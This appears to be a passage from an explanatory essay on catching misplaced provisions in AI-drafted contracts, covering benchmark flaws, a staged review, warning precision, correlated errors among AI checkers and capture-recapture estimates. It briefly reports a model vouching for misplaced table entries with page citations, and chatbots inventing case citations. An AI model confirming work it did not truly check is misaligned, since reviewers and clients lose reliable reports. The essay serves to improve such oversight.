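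The benchmarks deliberately leave out clauses of that kind. The CLAUSE filter and the annotators who worked with He and colleagues both removed any planted error that a reader could not recognize as wrong from the context. This is fair to the reviewers, since a test should not contain questions that nobody could answer. But clause 9.4 is wrong only in light of what the Buyer and the Supplier agreed, so both procedures would have removed it. The benchmarks therefore measure how well a model finds conflicts inside a document, but not how well it compares a document with a term sheet, which is the skill needed to catch the purest cases of misplacement.

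Another problem is that some models are tested on errors they helped to plant. GPT-4o wrote the errors in the financial documents, helped decide which ones to keep, and then scored highest on the test. Some of its lead may come from having filtered out errors that it could not recognize. The Gemini models are in a similar position on the CLAUSE benchmark. Gains from training on planted errors are also hard to interpret. He and colleagues improved the overall F1 score of Qwen3-14B by nearly 11 percentage points by training it on errors from the same GPT-4o process, but its score on clause conflicts rose by less than four points. The model may have become better at reviewing, or it may have learned what GPT-4o's planted errors look like.

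Errors that a model makes unprompted while drafting probably differ from planted ones in a more basic way, because the rest of the contract may be consistent with them. Someone who plants an error changes one passage of a sound document, so the rest still contains evidence of what the passage used to say. A drafting model writes the later clauses with the mistake already in its input. After putting the cap in Article 9, it might write an insurance clause and a summary of terms that fit a cap on leaks. A reviewer trained to look for contradictions would then find none. No experiment has tested how often this happens, but it follows from how these models write.

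The mix of errors is artificial too. He et al. compared their set with 50 real documents containing 187 errors. About 18% of the real errors needed reasoning across the document, against 27% of the planted ones, because the researchers deliberately included more of the harder kinds. The Chinese standards averaged 15 planted errors each, and half of the CUAD contracts were flawed. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, so none of these precision figures would carry over to ordinary contracts.

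In a better experiment, researchers would give models term sheets setting out agreed terms, have them draft complete contracts and revise them a few times, and then have lawyers compare every provision with the term sheet. This would measure how often models misplace provisions when nobody is trying to make them do so, a rate missing from all of this work. It would be expensive, since misplaced provisions may be rare. If the lawyers checked 300 contracts and found none, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of such contracts contain one.

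A version that takes less work would plant a different kind of error. Someone could take a contract with a known term sheet, move one clause to another article, and correct every reference so that the document stays consistent. Half of the reviewing models would get only the contract, and half would also get the term sheet. Both groups would also review unaltered contracts, to count false alarms. If the models found the moved clause only when they had the term sheet, the others lacked information, and a stronger model without the term sheet would do little better.

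## Reviewing one machine-drafted contract from start to finish

In a real review, unlike in the benchmarks, somebody knows what the Buyer and the Supplier agreed, and reviewers can compare the draft with the deal if someone has written it down. The review of the supply agreement below does this in six stages. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, so the last column of the table follows from the wording of the clause, not from an experiment.

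| Stage | Who does it | What it catches | Does it catch clause 9.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended effects, before drafting | Both sides' negotiators and lawyers | Points that the two sides have not settled or understand differently | No, there is no draft yet |
| Rule-based checks | Software | Missing targets, undefined terms, broken numbering | No |
| Description of what each clause does where it stands | A language model that did not write the draft | Clauses with no effect or a plainly odd one | No, a cap on leaks looks ordinary |
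| Comparison with the statement and a standard form | A person, perhaps with a second model's help | Effects nobody agreed, and agreed effects that no clause produces | Yes |
| Scenarios with sums of money | Someone who did not draft the contract | Clauses that combine to give the wrong amount | Yes |
| Reading of the whole contract | A lawyer who has not seen the earlier warnings | Unclear wording, and subjects that the statement left out | Only if the lawyer knows the deal |

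### Writing down the deal

The statement needs three lines on liability:

> 1. If the Supplier's goods are defective, the Supplier pays for the Buyer's loss, up to the last twelve months' fees.
>
> 2. If the Supplier leaks the Buyer's confidential information, the Supplier pays for the whole loss.
>
> 3. Nothing else limits what either side pays.

Each line describes a result in plain words, without article numbers or defined terms, so it cannot carry over a mistake from the draft. The third line is easy to forget, but without it, a stray cap on some other kind of loss would not contradict anything in the statement.

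The statement, like the expected answers for test cases, should come from the negotiators rather than from a draft, so they should write it before the contract is drafted. If both sides approve it by email, they also have evidence for a later rectification claim.

The drafting model should have the statement too, which lowers the chance of a misplaced cap but doesn't remove it.

### Describing each clause, then comparing

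After the rule-based checks, a language model writes down, for every clause, who owes what to whom, when, and up to what limit. It replaces phrases like "this Article" with what they refer to. A good description of clause 9.4 would be "This clause limits what the Supplier pays for leaking the Buyer's confidential information, but not what it pays for defective goods."

The model should describe the clause without seeing the statement, because otherwise it might describe what the clause ought to do. Asking for a description is also probably safer than asking the model to confirm that the text is correct. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts from published studies and had a model check it. Two of the changes swapped columns and rows, which left genuine entries in the wrong places. The model reported all 40 affected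 cells as correct and cited page numbers for them. This was one table and an older model, but a genuine entry in the wrong cell is very similar to a sound clause in the wrong article.

A person now compares the descriptions with the statement in both directions. The statement calls for a cap on liability for defective goods, but they find no such clause in the draft. In the other direction, they find that clause 9.4 caps liability for leaks, which line 2 of the statement rules out. The cap was probably meant for defective goods, so the likely repair is to make clause 9.4 apply to them instead of leaks.

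To find something missing from the draft, the reviewer has to start from the statement of intended effects. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on reliance on legal AI, separates errors that are present in a text from omissions, which reading can't reveal because nothing in the text points to what is absent. It concludes that someone has to redo the work. With the statement, the reviewer only has to look for each listed item in the draft, although this won't catch an item that the negotiators forgot.

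Comparing the draft with a standard form partly fills that gap. If the Supplier's usual contract has the cap in its liability article, software that matches clauses by their wording can report that the cap has moved. It can also report a missing clause, such as the usual one on late delivery. But it will also report every change the parties negotiated, and a standard form that caps all liability would suggest the wrong repair for clause 9.4.

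### A loss in the second month

The scenario with a £3 million loss from defective goods exposes the misplaced cap again. Scenarios can also reveal gaps in the deal itself. Suppose the Buyer pays about £33,000 a month and defective goods cause the £3 million loss six weeks after signing, when the Buyer has made one payment. Even with the cap in Article 12, where it belongs, the Supplier owes only about £33,000. The parties may not have wanted that, but comparing the contract with the statement would not reveal this because line 1 of the statement has the same flaw.

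After any repair, the rule-based checks and the scenarios have to run again. Moving clause 9.4 renumbers the clauses after it, and a model asked to make the move may change other text too.

### Why most warnings are false

Now suppose that a company reviews 1,000 provisions this way, perhaps in ten contracts, and 10 of them are misplaced. A checker finds 90% of the misplaced provisions but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It gives 9 true warnings and 99 false ones, a precision of about 8%. In general, if $\theta$ is the share of provisions that are misplaced, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of sound provisions that the checker flags,

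$$\text{precision}=\frac{\theta r}{\theta r+(1-\theta)f}.$$

Finding all 10 misplaced provisions would raise the checker's precision to only 9%, but flagging 1% of sound provisions instead of 10% would raise it to 48%. At five minutes each, the 108 warnings take nine hours to review. Those hours are worth spending when one misplaced cap can cost £2.6 million, provided that the reviewer reads the last warning as carefully as the first.

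The number of warnings is also a poor estimate of the number of errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which covers using a language model to count posts that break a platform's rules, gives the share of items flagged as $r\theta+f(1-\theta)$. Here that is 10.8%, almost eleven times the true rate of 1%. A company that knew $r$ and $f$ could calculate $\theta$, but a small error in $f$ would change the result a lot. If the checker really flagged 9% of sound provisions and not 10%, the same 108 warnings would mean that 2.2% of provisions were misplaced. To measure $f$ that precisely, people would have to check many sound provisions.

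### Adding a second checker

A second checker with the same error rates changes the result a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first checker's. The effect depends on whether a person reviews the provisions that both checkers flag or those that either one flags.

| Review of 1,000 provisions, 10 misplaced | Found | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 9 | 99 | 8% |
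| Two independent checkers, both must flag | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Two independent checkers, either may flag | 9.9 | 188.1 | 5% |
| Two identical checkers | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Requiring both checkers to flag a provision removes nine-tenths of the false warnings but misses about one more error. A second copy of the same model adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes. Most real pairs will fall between these cases. If the second checker repeats half of the first one's false warnings, for example, precision is only about 14%.

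Different models can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the answers of nine models from seven developers with the majority view of 100 people on how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, which should have happened less than once if their errors were independent. The usual formula for the number of independent votes in a group of $k$ judges with average correlation $\phi$ is $k/(1+(k-1)\phi)$, which gives 2.2 for nine judges with a correlation of 0.391. The best single model did about as well as the models' majority vote. The pairs came from a set on which people often disagree, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the effect.

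Newer models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge from another company.

The evidence on reviewing is more encouraging than the evidence on judging. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found that AI reviewers with similar success rates caught different errors, though reviewers with more similar designs overlapped more. A second reviewer with a different model and different instructions is therefore probably worth having, but the 45% in the table is not a safe assumption.

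### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two reviewers who keep separate lists can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about half of all errors. The 10 errors on the second list are then about half of the total, which makes the total about 20. The two reviewers found 16 between them, so they missed about 4.

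Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the formula to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it for two proofreaders in 1975. If a text has $e$ errors and the reviewers catch each one with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their lists have about $pe$ and $qe$ entries. If they work independently, about $pqe$ entries are on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap gives

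$$\frac{pe\times qe}{pqe}=e,\qquad\text{here}\qquad\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20.$$

So about four errors are still in the contract, though this estimate is rough. A common correction for small numbers, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, gives a total of 19.4 errors. With the variance formula that *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses for a similar calculation, the 95% range for the total is about 14 to 25. The reviewers have already found 16, so between zero and nine errors could remain.

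The lists also need cleaning before the calculation. The reviewers may describe the same error differently, one writing "Article 12 has no cap" and the other "clause 9.4 caps the wrong thing". If nobody notices the match, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimate rises to 24. False findings inflate the estimate too, because they lengthen the lists and seldom appear on both.

Underestimating the number of errors is more dangerous. If the contract has 20 errors and two copies of one model each find the same 12, the formula gives $12\times 12/12=12$. This looks like proof that no errors are left, although eight remain.

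The estimate is also too low when reviewers work separately, if some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose a contract has ten easy errors that each of two reviewers catches 90% of the time, and ten like clause 9.4 that each catches 10% of the time. On average each reviewer finds 10 errors, with 8.2 in common, so the estimated total is about 12.2. Together they have found 11.8, so the contract looks nearly clean, but about eight errors remain, almost all of them hard ones.

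### What happened in software inspection

Biologists used this calculation to count animals, marking the ones they caught and counting how many of those turned up in a second catch. Programmers borrowed it in the 1970s to estimate the bugs left after testing. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in inspections, where people read a document and list its faults, to 1992. The first trial covered 13 reviews of feature requirements and designs, but *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that the true number of faults was unknown. The inspectors found the estimates plausible, which is weak evidence because they had not seen the missing faults either.

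Briand, El-Emam and colleagues ran a better test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001). They used the fault lists of professionals at a NASA center who had each read requirements documents of 16 to 27 pages, with 15 to 29 known errors per document. The documents were in ordinary English, so the task was close to reading a contract. The estimates of the total number of errors were usually too low. With fewer than four readers, none of the six methods met the researchers' standard, which required a typical error within 20% and no extreme overestimates. With three readers, one of the better methods was still typically 27% too low.

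Hard errors were part of the reason. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated documents with 30 errors and two equally capable readers. When all the errors were easy, the typical estimate was exactly right. It was 27% too low when 10 were hard and 53% too low when 20 were hard. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise attributed the low estimates to assumptions that real reviews don't meet.

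Even so, El-Emam and Laitenberger thought the method useful for the simpler decision of whether to reread the document. Suppose two readers find 20 of 30 errors but underestimate the total as 24. They think they have found 83% of the errors, but they have found 67%. If the organization requires only 57%, the average for inspections in practice, it still correctly decides not to reread. In the simulation, the small-number correction led to better decisions than the usual practice of never rereading.

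For contracts, it seems right to use an estimate of missed errors as a reason to read again. An estimate of four is a good reason, but an estimate of zero is poor reassurance, especially if both reviewers worked only from the contract.

The estimate improves when reviewers use different evidence. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used the same idea to count AI agents' actions that were missing from logs. When two activity logs lost records in the same outages, the estimated range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and nothing in the output revealed the failure. Adding a different kind of record, the system's final state after the agents had finished, raised that to 269 runs. For a contract, one reviewer could compare descriptions with the statement while the other works through scenarios, since both methods can expose a misplaced cap.

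The two reviewers must still be looking for the same kinds of errors. If software finds 8 broken references and a lawyer finds 6 wrong effects, with only one error in common, the formula gives an estimate of 48 errors in total. That estimate is meaningless because each reviewer was looking for errors that the other ignored.

### How well people check machine drafts

The last stage depends on a lawyer's attention, and most of the evidence on that is indirect. None of the studies here measured how often lawyers catch misplaced provisions in machine-drafted contracts.

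In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review someone else's work. One checks it sentence by sentence against the relevant part of the contract, and another searches the contract for keywords. Only one mentioned how separate provisions and definitions affect each other, which a reviewer has to consider to catch the problem with clause 9.4.

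The same study supports splitting a text into small points. Two legal experts agreed 77% of the time on whether an answer about a contract was correct, and 88% of the time when they judged it point by point. Their agreement on relevance stayed at just over half, so splitting helps mainly with questions of fact. "What does this clause limit?" is closer to a question of fact than "Is this clause all right?".

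Enguehard and colleagues, who work for the contract software company Robin AI and for Amazon Web Services, also propose letting a model clear the answers it rates with high confidence, so that people review only the rest. They report time savings of up to half. On Robin AI's own data, the model's correctness scores matched the experts' 95% of the time, but more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so clearing every answer would have done nearly as well. If used on contracts, a system like this would probably clear clause 9.4, and no human would then read it.

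People rely on AI output more than they should. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes lawyers sanctioned by courts for citing invented cases. Some had thought the chatbot was something like a curated legal database, and others did not know it could make things up. Under professional guidance, including an American Bar Association opinion, lawyers are now expected to understand these limits. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described a harder problem, in which research tools produced reasonable-sounding text and cited real cases that did not support it.

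A confident tone doesn't help a reviewer decide what to check. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI assistants 60 problems on Indian contract law. The worst assistant, whose confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10, was confidently wrong on 31.7% of them, and the best on 6.7%.

Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive when errors are rare. Airport security staff are less likely to spot a weapon in an X-ray image when weapons almost never appear. Many airports therefore add images of weapons to the scans of real bags and tell screeners at once whether they caught them. A law firm could do the same by moving one clause in some of the drafts it sends for review. It would also learn roughly what share of misplaced clauses each reviewer catches, though only for errors of the kind it plants. The firm would need to keep the altered copy separate from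 the version for signing so that the planted error doesn't end up in the signed contract.

The lawyer should also write down findings before opening the list of warnings. Someone who starts from the warnings may do little more than confirm or dismiss them, and give the unflagged clauses a quick look at best. Starting from the warnings would also ruin the two-reviewer estimate, because the lawyer's list would overlap with the model's partly as a result of having read it.

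### Reviewing a bill instead

The other side's lawyer reads a contract with opposite interests and is more independent of the drafter than a second model could be. That lawyer may keep quiet about a mistake that favors their client, but will usually object to one that hurts their client. A bill has no counterparty. If it exempts charities from the wrong charge, the charities that lose may not hear about it until they get a demand for payment. Opposition members and affected groups can do part of this checking if they have time between the final text and the vote.

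The sponsor or ministry has to provide the statement of intended effects, and the legislature should be able to see it before voting. The statement should also include details that two companies can often leave out, such as when the rule starts and which territory it covers.

The reviewers then have to read the amended law as well as the bill. A model that describes what each provision does needs the existing statute with the changes made, including any that have passed but not yet taken effect. It also needs the provisions elsewhere that use an amended definition, since their effect may change even though their words don't. Checking these extra provisions produces more false warnings. If a 20-provision bill changes a definition that 300 sound provisions use, a checker that wrongly flags 10% of them will produce 30 false warnings, in addition to any from the bill itself.

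The effect of a provision's position can also change after a statute is enacted. In a signed contract, "this Article" covers the same clauses until both parties agree to a change. But a statute's cap on liability "under this Part" also covers any section that a later legislature adds to that Part, so a well-placed provision can become misplaced even if its own wording stays the same. Whoever drafts the later amendment would have to check for that.
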